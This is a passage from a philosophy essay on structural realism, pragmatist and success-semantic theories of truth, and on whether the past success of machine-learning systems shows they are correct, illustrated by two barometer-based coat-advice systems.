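*Structural realists* limit the no-miracles argument in another way. They hold that a theory's success supports belief in the relations it describes, but not in its account of what stands in those relations. Their view responds to the many past theories that predicted well but turned out to be false. John Worrall's best-known example, from 1989, is Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, which Worrall thought was right about the structure of light but wrong about its nature. Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an invisible elastic medium, which doesn't exist. But his equations for how much light a surface reflects survived unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism.

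The network that Lemos and colleagues trained fits this view. Beisbart points out that they showed only that certain quantities inside it had the values of Newtonian forces, not that the network recognised them as forces. A structural realist can accept that the quantities stand in the right relations to mass and distance without claiming anything more.

In the weather example, an observer might conclude that a hidden factor with two states influences both the barometer and the storms, and that the barometer doesn't influence the storms. This is enough to predict what happens when someone jams the needle. But the observer still wouldn't know that the hidden factor is air pressure, so the conclusion wouldn't help anyone change that factor directly.

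A purely structural claim can also be too weak. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that if a theory asserts only that some relations with a certain pattern exist, any large enough collection of things makes it true, because one can always define relations to fit. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem in networks, where a flexible enough map matches any network to any algorithm. The weather claim avoids this because it specifies its relations by what happens when somebody intervenes. Redefining the barometer can't make the claim true, because whether moving the needle changes the storms doesn't depend on the definition.

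## Pragmatist theories of truth and successful action

In the no-miracles argument, success is evidence of truth, which presupposes that the two are separate. Pragmatists hold that we can't understand what it is for a belief to be true, or even what it is about, without considering what happens when people act on it. If they are right, inferring truth from success might take less argument than it seems to. But the founders of pragmatism disagreed about truth, and their differences are clearest for beliefs that work for a while and then fail.

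### Peirce, James and Dewey

In 1878 Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, restates his view in terms of action. Peirce took a belief to be a habit of action. A true belief is an "indefeasible" habit, one that no further experience or argument would overturn.

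William James wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that the true is whatever proves good to believe. According to Misak, he tended to identify truth with what works or satisfies here and now. Peirce objected that if truth is a kind of satisfaction, it can't be anyone's actual satisfaction, only what people would find satisfying if they pushed inquiry as far as it could go. (James did add that a true belief has to be useful in the long run and on the whole.)

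John Dewey mostly avoided the word "truth". In *Logic* (1938) he preferred to speak of *warranted assertion*, a claim that people have earned the right to rely on through inquiry. A claim can lose its warrant after further inquiry. When Dewey needed a definition of truth, he endorsed Peirce's.

Suppose a fisherman believes that barometer readings cause storms. He plans his trips by the barometer and does well for ten years. Then someone jams the needle at a high reading, and he sails into a gale. Peirce would say that the belief was false all along, and that the error went unnoticed for ten years only because nobody had investigated far enough. Moving the needle by hand would have exposed it at any time.

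James discussed a similar case, Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre of the universe and was useful for centuries until new experience no longer fit it. He called such theories true within the limits of the experience they had served, though false in an absolute sense. On that view, the fisherman's belief was true for barometers that nobody had touched.

Dewey would judge the fisherman's claims by what his inquiries had warranted. Ten years of trips warranted using the needle to plan new ones until he found it jammed, but they never warranted the claim about causes, because he had never moved the needle to see what happened.

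None of these views lets an observer infer from a belief's past success that it will survive a new kind of test. Applying Peirce's definition requires forecasting how further investigation would turn out. James's "relative" truth covers only the conditions in which the belief has already worked, and Dewey's warrant extends only as far as the inquiry behind it.

A belief can also be useful but false. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel, 2004) discusses the belief that one won't get hurt in a coming fight, which makes people fight better. On a simple reading of James, the belief's usefulness counts in favour of its truth. Later pragmatists avoided this result by giving success a different role in their theories.

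### How success can fix what a belief is about

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Misak counts as Peirce's heir, used success to explain a belief's content rather than its truth. His 1927 example, which Nanay (2012) discusses in *Success semantics*, is a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that "any set of actions for whose utility *p* is a necessary and sufficient condition" could count as a belief that *p*. On this view, the chicken believes that the caterpillars are poisonous, though it has no words for this.

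J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. A belief's *truth condition* is what has to be the case for the belief to be true. In Whyte's version, T is the truth condition of a belief B if

for every desire D: when T holds, the action that B and D would together cause fulfils D.

Philosophers call this approach *success semantics*. Strictly, T should be the weakest condition that gives this guarantee. "There is water in the flask and today is Tuesday" also guarantees success for someone who believes there is water in the flask, but the belief isn't about Tuesday. Ramsey's requirement that the condition be "necessary" excludes such additions.

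The words "every desire" matter because the same belief can guide actions with different goals. Someone who believes that there is water in the flask will drink from it when thirsty, pour it on a small fire, or empty it over a dry plant. Each action works only if the flask has water in it. Dokic and Engel say that the truth condition is whatever stays the same in the world while the goals change. This resembles an invariance test in which goals vary instead of environments.

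The principle uses success to determine a belief's content, not to define truth. Whether the belief is true depends on whether the world is as the belief represents it. Ramsey thought that to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is to say no more than that Caesar was murdered. The principle also concerns all the actions that a belief *would* cause, so the useful false belief about the fight is not a counterexample. Anyone who used the same belief to decide whether to bring bandages would make the wrong choice.

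Whyte's principle explains why the coat task reveals so little about causes. Taking a coat when the barometer reading is low is useful if a storm comes, whatever caused the storm. So the state behind the action counts as a belief that a storm is coming, but the coat's usefulness does not make it a belief that readings cause storms. Someone would show that causal belief by holding the needle at high to get calm weather.

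Uncertain beliefs need separate treatment. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida is 50% confident of something and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false. Her action succeeds when what she half believes is false, so the principle seems to give her belief the opposite of its real content. Dokic and Engel reply that the content is whatever would guarantee success if she held the belief with certainty. On this view, an observer has to work out what Ida would do if she were certain, because the content can't be read directly off her bet.

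### True beliefs and failed actions

A true belief can lead to failure when combined with a false one. Someone who knows that the cookies are in the cupboard but wrongly thinks that the cupboard is in the kitchen will search the kitchen and find nothing. Nanay uses the cookies to explain the standard reply that success depends on sets of beliefs, and that each belief belongs to many sets. The same belief also helps guide someone who wants to hide the cookies from a guest or save them from ants. An observer can compare these cases, much as one solves simultaneous equations, to find what the belief contributes to all of them.

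Even an agent with no false beliefs can fail. An agent may correctly believe that the cookies are in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen, yet fail to get them because the door is locked, which the agent had never considered. Robert Brandom raised this objection in 1994, remarking that ignorance can prevent success as much as error can. There is no obvious limit to such obstacles. John Perry pointed out that someone who reaches for a glass of water relies on the force of gravity. On the moon the water might fly into their face, though it would be strange to blame a false belief about gravity.

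Whyte replies that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. If the cupboard is locked, this *no-impediment belief* is false, so the agent did have a false belief. Nanay objects that this reply fails on either reading of the no-impediment belief.

- It might be a belief that people need in order to act at all. But a person can act without believing that the door is locked and also without believing that it is unlocked. People also try things that they think have only some chance of working, and the truth of "this might work" guarantees nothing.
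- It might be whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others. Then true beliefs do guarantee success, but only because Whyte has defined one of them to do so.

Brandom had already complained that such a belief makes the theory trivial. If someone believes "reaching into this cupboard will get me cookies", the truth of that belief alone guarantees success. Success then doesn't depend on the content of their other beliefs, so it can't help to determine that content.

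### Attempts to repair the principle

Dokic and Engel try to supply the missing beliefs by counting implicit ones. They call a belief *implicit* if the agent has never considered it but would be justified in forming it from the experience of acting. Someone who is successfully drinking from a flask is in a position to know that it has no hole, that the cap isn't stuck, and so on. An agent can therefore have an unlimited number of beliefs about obstacles without having thought about any of them.

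González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that Dokic and Engel's appeal to implicit knowledge provides the beliefs in the wrong cases. The success of the drinking entitles the drinker to believe that the flask has no hole. When the flask does have a hole, the drinker gets no water and has no such entitlement. But that is the case in which success semantics needs an implicit false belief to explain the failure.

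Simon Blackburn gave up the guarantee that acting on true beliefs succeeds. Roughly, he held that a thought refers to a thing if actions based on such thoughts, when they succeed, typically do so partly because of something about that thing. An action that fails because a cupboard is locked doesn't refute this, since the account only has to explain successes. But a success can have many explanations. Drinking from a flask works partly because the flask contains water and partly because it has no hole, so Blackburn needs some way to exclude the absence of a hole from what the thought is about. González de Prado Salas argues that unnoticed obstacles undermine this version too.

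Nanay returns to Ramsey's more modest aim of explaining only some simple mental states. He applies the idea to *pragmatic representations*, the states that immediately guide an action, such as those that represent a cup's position and size as one reaches for it. Correct pragmatic representations make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

González de Prado Salas also rejects this repair. The flask example shows why it is hard to replace a guarantee with a probability. Suppose the flask contains water half the time and, independently, has no hole nine times in ten, and that nothing else can go wrong.

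| What is the case | Chance that drinking succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 45% |
| No hole | 50% |
| Water in the flask | 90% |
| Water in the flask and no hole | 100% |

If a belief's content is anything that makes success more likely, the absence of a hole counts as content. If it is whatever makes success most likely, it has to include the absence of every possible obstacle. The probabilities alone don't single out "there is water in the flask" as the content, so the account needs some other fact about the agent.

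One could instead say that truth guarantees success only under normal conditions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains normal conditions historically, as roughly those in which a creature's ancestors used such representations successfully enough for evolution to preserve them. This accounts for the moon example, because no one's ancestors drank there. But it also means that truth doesn't guarantee success in unfamiliar conditions, where an observer most wants to rely on that guarantee. A true belief might fail on the moon, and the failure would not be evidence that it was false.

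### Nozick on robust success

The critics' objections do not refute the weaker claim that true beliefs usually help people get what they want. Robert Nozick thought truth explains this. According to Dell'Utri's *Truth and Fallibilism* (2005), Nozick took truth to be correspondence with the facts but left the nature of correspondence to future inquiry.

Nozick accepted that false beliefs can bring success, but he thought they don't bring *robust* success, which extends across many purposes and situations. A fisherman who falsely believes that a barometer's needle controls the weather can still use it to plan trips successfully, but he will fail if he tries to calm the sea by holding the needle at high.

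Newton's theory is a harder case because its success was very robust. For two centuries it served almost every purpose. Nozick explained this by saying that its results match those of relativity, and they very nearly do at ordinary speeds and in weak gravity. The small difference does affect some newer purposes. As relativity predicts, clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so a navigation system built on Newton's theory alone would soon be useless.

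The explanation depends on comparing Newton's theory with relativity. Someone in 1850 knew how widely Newton's theory had succeeded but couldn't have known where it would fail. Robust success across the purposes people happen to have is therefore better evidence that a belief will serve similar purposes than that it is true.

Dell'Utri sees a deeper tension in Nozick's view. Nozick thought evolution had shaped our basic concepts, and that science might one day replace even the concept of truth with something that serves the same purpose. Dell'Utri replies that once we explain our concepts by evolution, we can say they succeed because they suit our surroundings, without mentioning truth. Leplin's answer to van Fraassen applies here too, since a concept's history doesn't explain why acting on a particular belief works today.

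### Success by coincidence

People sometimes succeed because two false beliefs cancel out. In an example from González de Prado Salas, a traveller thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Defenders of success semantics reply that the actions that would follow from a belief would *all* succeed only if the belief is true. If the traveller told a friend with an accurate watch that the train leaves at five, the friend would miss it.

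Such cases also bear on whether truth explains success at all. *Deflationists* deny that it does. They hold that truth has no hidden nature to discover, and that "true" is mainly a convenient word for generalizing, as in "everything she said was true". In Paul Horwich's example, Bill wants a beer and gets one by nodding. On the deflationist view, the explanation is that he believed nodding would get him a beer and it did, and saying that his belief was *true* adds nothing to this.

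Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, tests this explanation with a game show in which the host puts a million-pound cheque in box X and the contestant has to choose the right box. Alison chooses X and wins. Bryan also chooses X, but loses because someone has secretly moved the cheque to box Y. Callum chooses X after his cheque has been moved in the same way, but an eccentric billionaire in the audience, who loves box X, gives him a million pounds for choosing it.

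Horwich's pattern fits both Callum and Alison, since each believed that choosing X would bring a million pounds, and in each case it did. But Alison's success was to be expected, while Callum's was a coincidence. Gamester concludes that the deflationist's explanation leaves out the truth of Alison's belief about where the cheque was.

Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, defends deflationism by distinguishing two readings of "her belief was true". The sentence can mean that a particular proposition was true and she believed it, or that her state of belief had *some* true content, whatever that was. On the second reading, Bill and a man who got a free puppy from his neighbour succeeded for the same reason, though their beliefs had nothing in common. Wrenn argues that deflationists can use "true" to state this general pattern, and can therefore tell Alison's success from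 Callum's, without claiming that truth is a property that has causal power.

In the earlier paper *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn also denied that the rival view explains success any better. On that view, a belief's past causes determine what it refers to. But whether an action succeeds depends on what the belief causes now, not on where it came from.

Both sides of this dispute accept that true beliefs tend to help people succeed, so an observer doesn't have to settle it. The observer does need to know whether a given success resembles Alison's or Callum's, and one win doesn't show which. Philip Kitcher pointed out that true beliefs on a subject bring success across a range of related tasks, so testing a belief against other purposes is more informative than counting wins. If Callum had wanted to hand the cheque itself to a friend, his belief would have led him to hand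 over an empty box.

### Fixing content and confirming it

An observer using success semantics interprets a belief by finding the condition under which actions based on it succeed. If the observer then cites those successes as evidence that the belief is correct, they have already been used to interpret it. When the observer sees only successful actions and takes the belief's content to be some condition that held every time, the belief will come out true on every occasion, however the agent formed it. Someone who interpreted the fisherman's beliefs this way could never discover a false belief about causes from the ten good years.

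If instead something other than success fixes a belief's content, such as the causes that produced the belief, then success is separate from content and can count as evidence that the content is correct. But we still have to show that it does count, and that successful false beliefs aren't too common. The no-miracles argument is an attempt to show this, but it faces difficulties about priors.

So if success determines content, an observer can't treat it as independent evidence that the content is correct. If success doesn't determine content, the observer needs a further argument to infer correct content from success.

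Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a related problem about explanation in 1996. If a belief's truth condition is defined as what makes the action succeed, then "she succeeded because her belief was true" means little more than "she succeeded because the conditions for success were met." Wrenn similarly observes that success semantics explains the truth of a belief by the success of actions, not the other way round.

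*Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that ascribing content can still explain success well, but only if content *is* linked to success. A definitional link doesn't always make an explanation empty. We call something the key to a door because it opens that door, yet "Ann had the key and Ben didn't" explains why only Ann got in. It excludes other explanations, such as that someone let her in, and predicts that she could get in again tomorrow.

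In 2007, Nicholas Shea proposed a different answer, which adds the requirement that a simple creature's representation correlate with the condition it represents. On this account, the chicken's state is about poison only if avoiding the caterpillars is useful when they are poisonous and the state occurs more often when they are. The correlation isn't part of the definition of success, so saying that the chicken succeeded because it was right explains something. An observer can also check the correlation separately, by testing the caterpillars for poison before the chicken sees them.

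These replies defend explanation, which is easier than providing independent evidence. An observer can still get some evidence of that kind, because Whyte's principle covers every desire while any actual record covers only a few. Suppose an observer has only seen a woman drink from her flask. Her successes fit both a belief that it contains water and a belief that it contains something drinkable. If she then throws the contents on a burning pan of paper and the fire goes out, the observer gets evidence that another drink would not have provided. Her choice suggests that she believed it was water, and the result suggests that she was right, since brandy would have fed the flames.

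## Pragmatist accounts of machine learning

Several recent writers have applied pragmatist ideas to trained systems, but they disagree about what a system's success establishes. A small example illustrates their differences. Two systems advise a walker on whether to take a coat. Both receive the barometer reading and a note describing any change to the instrument or the climate. Follower recommends a coat whenever the reading is low. Checker does the same unless the note says that someone has jammed the needle, in which case it never recommends a coat. With the rewards used earlier, their average daily scores are as follows.

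| Environment | Tested? | Follower | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Yes | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Low pressure on nine days in ten | Yes | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Needle jammed at high | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Needle jammed at low | No | −2 | 0 |

If the testers see only the advice and its results, the two systems have identical records until somebody jams the needle at "low".

### "If it works, it is true"

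Bikić and Mukherjee (2024) take the simplest position in *Pragmatist Intelligence*. They equate truth with usefulness, so an arrangement of settings and data counts as true if it produces a network that fits its target. They draw on the neopragmatism of Richard Rorty, who thought of beliefs as ways of coping with the world and denied that knowledge mirrors it. On their reading, a network's parameters form switching patterns that survived training because they reduced the error, and these parameters don't depict anything.

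Bikić and Mukherjee argue that training selects parameters only for fit, and that a pattern can improve the fit without resembling anything outside the network. They compare networks to pigeons that experimenters trained to detect breast cancer in images. The pigeons have no concept of illness, but Bikić and Mukherjee think only the birds' behaviour matters.

In the pigeon study by Levenson and colleagues (2015), the birds learned to sort microscope images of breast tissue and did well on new ones. They also learned to sort suspicious masses in mammograms, but only by memorising the training images, and they failed on new ones. An observer who knew only that the birds had learned both tasks couldn't have said which skill would carry over to new images.

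The argument also shows only that parameters *need not* represent anything. Bikić and Mukherjee often conclude that parameters in actual networks *do not*. The Othello network counts against that conclusion, because its moves changed when researchers edited its internal board. The internal board would still track the real board and guide the moves even if one called it just another useful switching pattern.

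On this account, Follower and Checker are equally true before the failure, and it makes no sense to ask which of them is right about the weather. Bikić and Mukherjee do see a related danger, which they call "epistemic myopia". A network keeps only what helps it fit its target, whereas mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before cryptography made them useful. Checker's rule about jammed needles makes no difference to its score in the three tested environments, so training a network in them would not favour learning the rule.

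### Truth as what survives a change of setting

Lopez-Paz also connects truth with usefulness, but he requires that usefulness hold across environments. He criticizes reliance on *likelihood*, the probability that a model assigns to the data. Developers train language models to make their training text as probable as possible. If that text repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model would rate the sentence as probable. We reject it because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it. Conversely, a report that a particular person won the lottery is improbable even when it's true.

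Likelihood can favour the less accurate model even on simple yes-or-no questions. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on eight questions and 1% on two others, so it is right 80% of the time. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 49% on all ten, so it is always wrong. Yet the second model assigns the ten right answers a joint probability nearly nine times as high, because the first model's two confident mistakes greatly reduce its joint probability.

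Lopez-Paz proposes to judge truth by invariance, and one of his four arguments for this is pragmatist. Following Nozick, he suggests that people first valued truth because true beliefs, like money, serve almost any purpose, while false beliefs rarely bring robust success. Woodward's account links this usefulness to invariance, since people can use a relation for control if it holds under interventions.

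This is a good argument that true causal beliefs will be useful in many settings. It is a much weaker argument that useful causal beliefs are true, because a belief can be useful in every setting that someone has compared and still be false. Whether usefulness supports truth therefore depends on which settings the comparison should include.

Nozick's definition says that an objective fact is invariant under all *admissible* transformations, and Lopez-Paz accepts that nobody can list these in advance. His example is length. Physicists once took an object's length to be the same for every observer. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds measure different lengths, and what stays the same is a combination of time and distance:

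c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz².

Physicists changed what counted as objective when they changed the set of admissible transformations. Lopez-Paz therefore adopts Woodward's view that invariance comes in degrees, and adds that one relation is more invariant than another if it holds under every change the other does and some further ones.

Both systems have passed unless jamming the needle at low is an admissible change, in which case neither has passed until someone tries it. The data from the tested environments give a reason to try it. A storm follows a high reading on 18% of ordinary days, but on 50% of days when the needle is jammed at high. So the relation between readings and storms is not invariant, and a careful tester would want to know which system relies on it, which the recorded advice doesn't show.

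For language models, Lopez-Paz sketches a test in which the model supplies the settings itself:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer from each perspective. For a set of symptoms, these might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, it should decline to answer.

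Developers could then train the model on the common answer. Unlike a majority vote among repeated answers to one prompt, this procedure varies the context and compares the reasoning behind the answers. Lopez-Paz hopes that it will work better than invariant risk minimisation did, because a written explanation carries more information than a label. An explanation might show that a model called something a waterbird only because there was water in the picture. One faithful explanation from Follower would distinguish it from Checker. However, Lopez-Paz reports no experiments, and the test depends on the explanations being faithful.

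Lopez-Paz also concedes that one model's perspectives aren't independent sources. If three independent sources each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, all three will be wrong together on one question in 1,000. Three personas of one model with the same error rate, all repeating errors from its training text, will be wrong together on one question in ten. To catch such errors, Lopez-Paz recommends other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Experiments matter most for causal claims because they change the system being studied, for example by jamming a needle, whereas a new persona changes only the prompt.

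### Models as tools for a purpose

In *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, Loftus (2024) sets aside the definition of truth and asks whether a model is useful for a certain purpose. If engineers based an algorithm for controlling self-driving cars on classical mechanics, objecting that classical mechanics is false would be pointless unless they planned to use the algorithm in rockets travelling near the speed of light. Quantum mechanics has survived every test so far but would be a bad choice for the car.

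Loftus uses this view to defend causal models. Reviewers criticise these models for making more assumptions than predictive models, but researchers with only predictive models often draw causal conclusions too. In one survey of 1,170 articles from health journals, few declared an interest in causal effects, yet 60.3% of the discussion sections recommended some action. Loftus thinks it is better to state the causal assumptions openly, partly because experiments can then refute them. If someone changes X and Y stays the same, this is evidence against the claim that X causes Y, but not against a model that merely predicts Y from X.

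Whether this approach separates Follower from Checker depends on the walker's purpose. If the barometer hangs in a locked case, either system will do. If a neighbour likes to tamper with it, the walker needs to know what a forced low reading means, and the predictive record can't show this. Loftus would have the walker adopt a causal model and test the part that matters, here by forcing the needle to low. That test would expose Follower before the walker relied on it.

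The vehicle example is persuasive mainly because engineers can use relativity to calculate how wrong classical mechanics is. For a car moving at 30 metres a second, the error in its momentum is about five parts in a thousand trillion. Nobody has a comparable theory of where a trained network's rule fails, so it is much harder to tell which purposes the network suits.

Loftus warns of this danger, using Richard Feynman's term "cargo cult science". In Feynman's story, islanders build imitation runways and a control hut so that cargo planes will land, but no planes come. Loftus thinks machine learning is especially vulnerable because standardised tasks and automated tools let students quickly achieve the appearance of success. The warning is sound, but no one can tell from a high score whether it applies to them, because a model that imitates the right method can score as well as one that uses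 it. Distinguishing the two takes some knowledge of how the model works.

### Explanations that support interventions

Interpretability researchers face the same question about their explanations of networks. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatist view that an explanation is valuable if it lets researchers predict a network's failures or steer its behaviour, even if nobody can prove that it describes the network's real computation. A pragmatist treats two theories as equivalent if they support the same predictions and interventions.

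This standard can be demanding. Researchers could use a probe to read parts of speech from the activity of BERT, an earlier language model, with over 97% accuracy. But Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that how easily a probe can read a property doesn't indicate how much the model's performance depends on it. A probe's accuracy therefore shows that an explanation helps researchers read the model's activity, but not that it would help them control what the model does.

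The phrase "the same interventions" is ambiguous between the interventions people have tried and all the ones they could try. Follower and Checker are equivalent in the first sense but not in the second. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

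A researcher with access to the two systems' internals could also tell them apart without touching the barometer. On an ordinary day with a low reading, the researcher could edit the activity that carries the note so that it reports a jammed needle. Checker would stop recommending a coat and Follower would not. (In a case this simple, sending both systems a false note would also work.) The edit requires the researcher to think of tampering and find the right activity to change.

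Joshi and colleagues reject a wholly pragmatic approach to interpretability. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers measure their progress by performance on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the real goal. If the three tested environments are the proxy, Follower is such a case. This reply seems right, but it means that usefulness supports a general claim only when researchers also have evidence that it will extend beyond the proxy.

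### Prediction and competence

Jun Otsuka's book *Thinking about Statistics* (2023) connects statistical methods with theories of knowledge. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book links only model selection to pragmatism, and links deep learning to virtue epistemology, which traces knowledge to the abilities of the knower.

Model selection means choosing between statistical models of different complexity. A standard tool is the Akaike information criterion,

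AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The model with the lowest score wins. The score estimates how well each model will predict new data from the same source, and the winner may be false.

Suppose a thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high on average, with random scatter of variance 1. One model wrongly sets the average error to zero, and the other estimates it from the data. After 50 readings, the false model predicts the next reading's error with an expected squared error of 1.01, compared with 1.02 for the other, whose estimate is still noisy. The second model predicts better only after 100 readings, which is also when its AIC score becomes the better one on average. A pragmatist can use the false model until then. In *Why does statistics matter to philosophy*, Otsuka relates this way of choosing models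 to Dennett's "real patterns", which are roughly regularities that make prediction more efficient.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) would pick the wrong coat system. Suppose each system came from a fitted statistical model, and Checker's has one extra parameter for tampering. Their advice fits the record equally well, so the extra parameter makes Checker's score 2 points worse, and AIC selects Follower. AIC is working as intended, because it estimates success on new data from the same source, and that source never included a case where the needle was jammed at low.

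Virtue epistemology implies the opposite. On this view, someone has knowledge when they get something right through competence, as when an archer hits the target by skill rather than because of a lucky gust. When the needle was jammed at high, both models gave the best advice, but Checker did so by disregarding the reading, while Follower relied on a useless instrument that happened to point the right way. Only Checker succeeded through competence, and that would be true even if nobody ever jammed the needle at low.

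An observer who sees only the advice can't tell which system was competent. The difficulty is greater for large networks because, in Otsuka's view, they may use categories of their own that people would have to translate.

Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, also exclude lucky successes. A broken clock is right twice a day, they note, but no machine could learn the time from it. They define learning as successful computation, which requires results that are true most of the time. This reverses the pragmatist order of explanation, since it defines success in terms of truth.

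In *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, Lin (2024) objects to Otsuka's divisions, arguing that classical statistics, model selection and machine learning all rest on the reliability of their methods. He understands reliability in a way that fits *internalism*, the view that a belief's justification depends on what is available from the believer's perspective.

### Justified relative to what one already assumes

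Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains what the mathematics of learning can guarantee from such a perspective. Suppose a learner has a fixed class of four rules for predicting storms: always, never, when the reading is low, and when the reading is high. It chooses the rule with the fewest errors on its training data. A standard theorem guarantees that about 1,000 independently sampled days are enough for a 95% probability that the chosen rule's error rate on new days from the same distribution is within 10 percentage points of the best rule's.

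The guarantee holds for every distribution, but it doesn't say that the best of the four rules is any good. A chosen rule's error has two parts:

error of the chosen rule = error of the best rule in the class + shortfall of the chosen rule.

The theorem limits only the second part. The first part depends on whether the class suits the problem, and the *no-free-lunch theorems* show that no learning method does well in every possible situation. Sterkenburg concludes that learning theory can justify a method only relative to the assumptions people express in their choice of class.

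He places this in a pragmatist tradition that runs from Peirce to Isaac Levi. On their view, inquirers begin with beliefs they don't actually doubt and need to justify only changes to those beliefs. This pragmatism differs from Bikić and Mukherjee's because, on this view, success alone never makes a rule true or justified.

On the tested days, Follower and Checker make the same errors, so a learner that minimises errors could return either. Follower is simpler, but Sterkenburg argues that learning theory gives no reason to prefer the simpler of two individual rules with equal scores. It supports preferring simple *classes* of rules, because they need less data.

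The theory gives no reason to prefer Checker either. Its guarantee assumes that future days come from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover a new kind of tampering. Sterkenburg accepts Kevin Kelly's point that people act on what they learn and that their actions can change the distribution. He treats this as a limit on the theory's scope. Anyone who understands the theory's assumptions therefore knows, before the needle jams, that it gives no basis for choosing between the two systems.

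This kind of justification is hardest to apply to deep learning. Sterkenburg acknowledges that engineers often find a network's design by trial and error and then rely on the network's score on held-out data. The design still favours some rules over others, but nobody fully understands which. This makes it difficult to judge whether the method is justified relative to its assumptions, because nobody can state them.

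### Useful for what?

One objection applies to every account that relies on past usefulness. Follower was as useful as Checker throughout the tests, but this did not show what would happen when the needle jammed at low. Bikić and Mukherjee partly anticipate the objection by noting that people who call something useful often omit what it is useful *for*.

A pragmatist can reply that usefulness must be judged over a stated range of purposes and conditions. "Follower is useful" is then short for a fuller claim, such as "Follower is useful for choosing coats as long as nobody jams the needle at low," which remains true after the failure. But someone has to state the range before the results come in. Otherwise a defender could rescue any system by excluding whatever it failed at.

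Stating a range also changes what counts as evidence. If the range includes conditions that nobody has tried, calling a system useful over that range is a prediction, and past success in other conditions isn't enough to support it. If testers can list the conditions, they can get better evidence by testing a random sample. A system that passes in 300 randomly chosen conditions probably fails in fewer than 1% of them overall, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This justifies a belief about the range as a whole but gives no assurance about any particular condition, so a walker who fears that the needle is jammed at low should test that condition directly.

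The list may also leave out the condition that matters. Lopez-Paz argues that the world keeps producing new environments, so people will always use systems partly outside the conditions in which they were trained. He is responding to the suggestion that a model with enough data would eventually see every correlation in every environment. For the same reason, any list that testers write will be incomplete.

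A pragmatist could respond by making the range of settings very wide. Loftus points out that, given Richens and Everitt's theorem, anyone who wants accurate predictions across many different settings must in a sense care about causality. If the range is wide enough, the pragmatist and the realist will both want a system with the right causal model, and they will have the same difficulty showing that they have one. The pragmatist needs much less when the range is narrow. For example, a walker whose barometer stays in a locked case can rely on Follower without any opinion about what causes storms.
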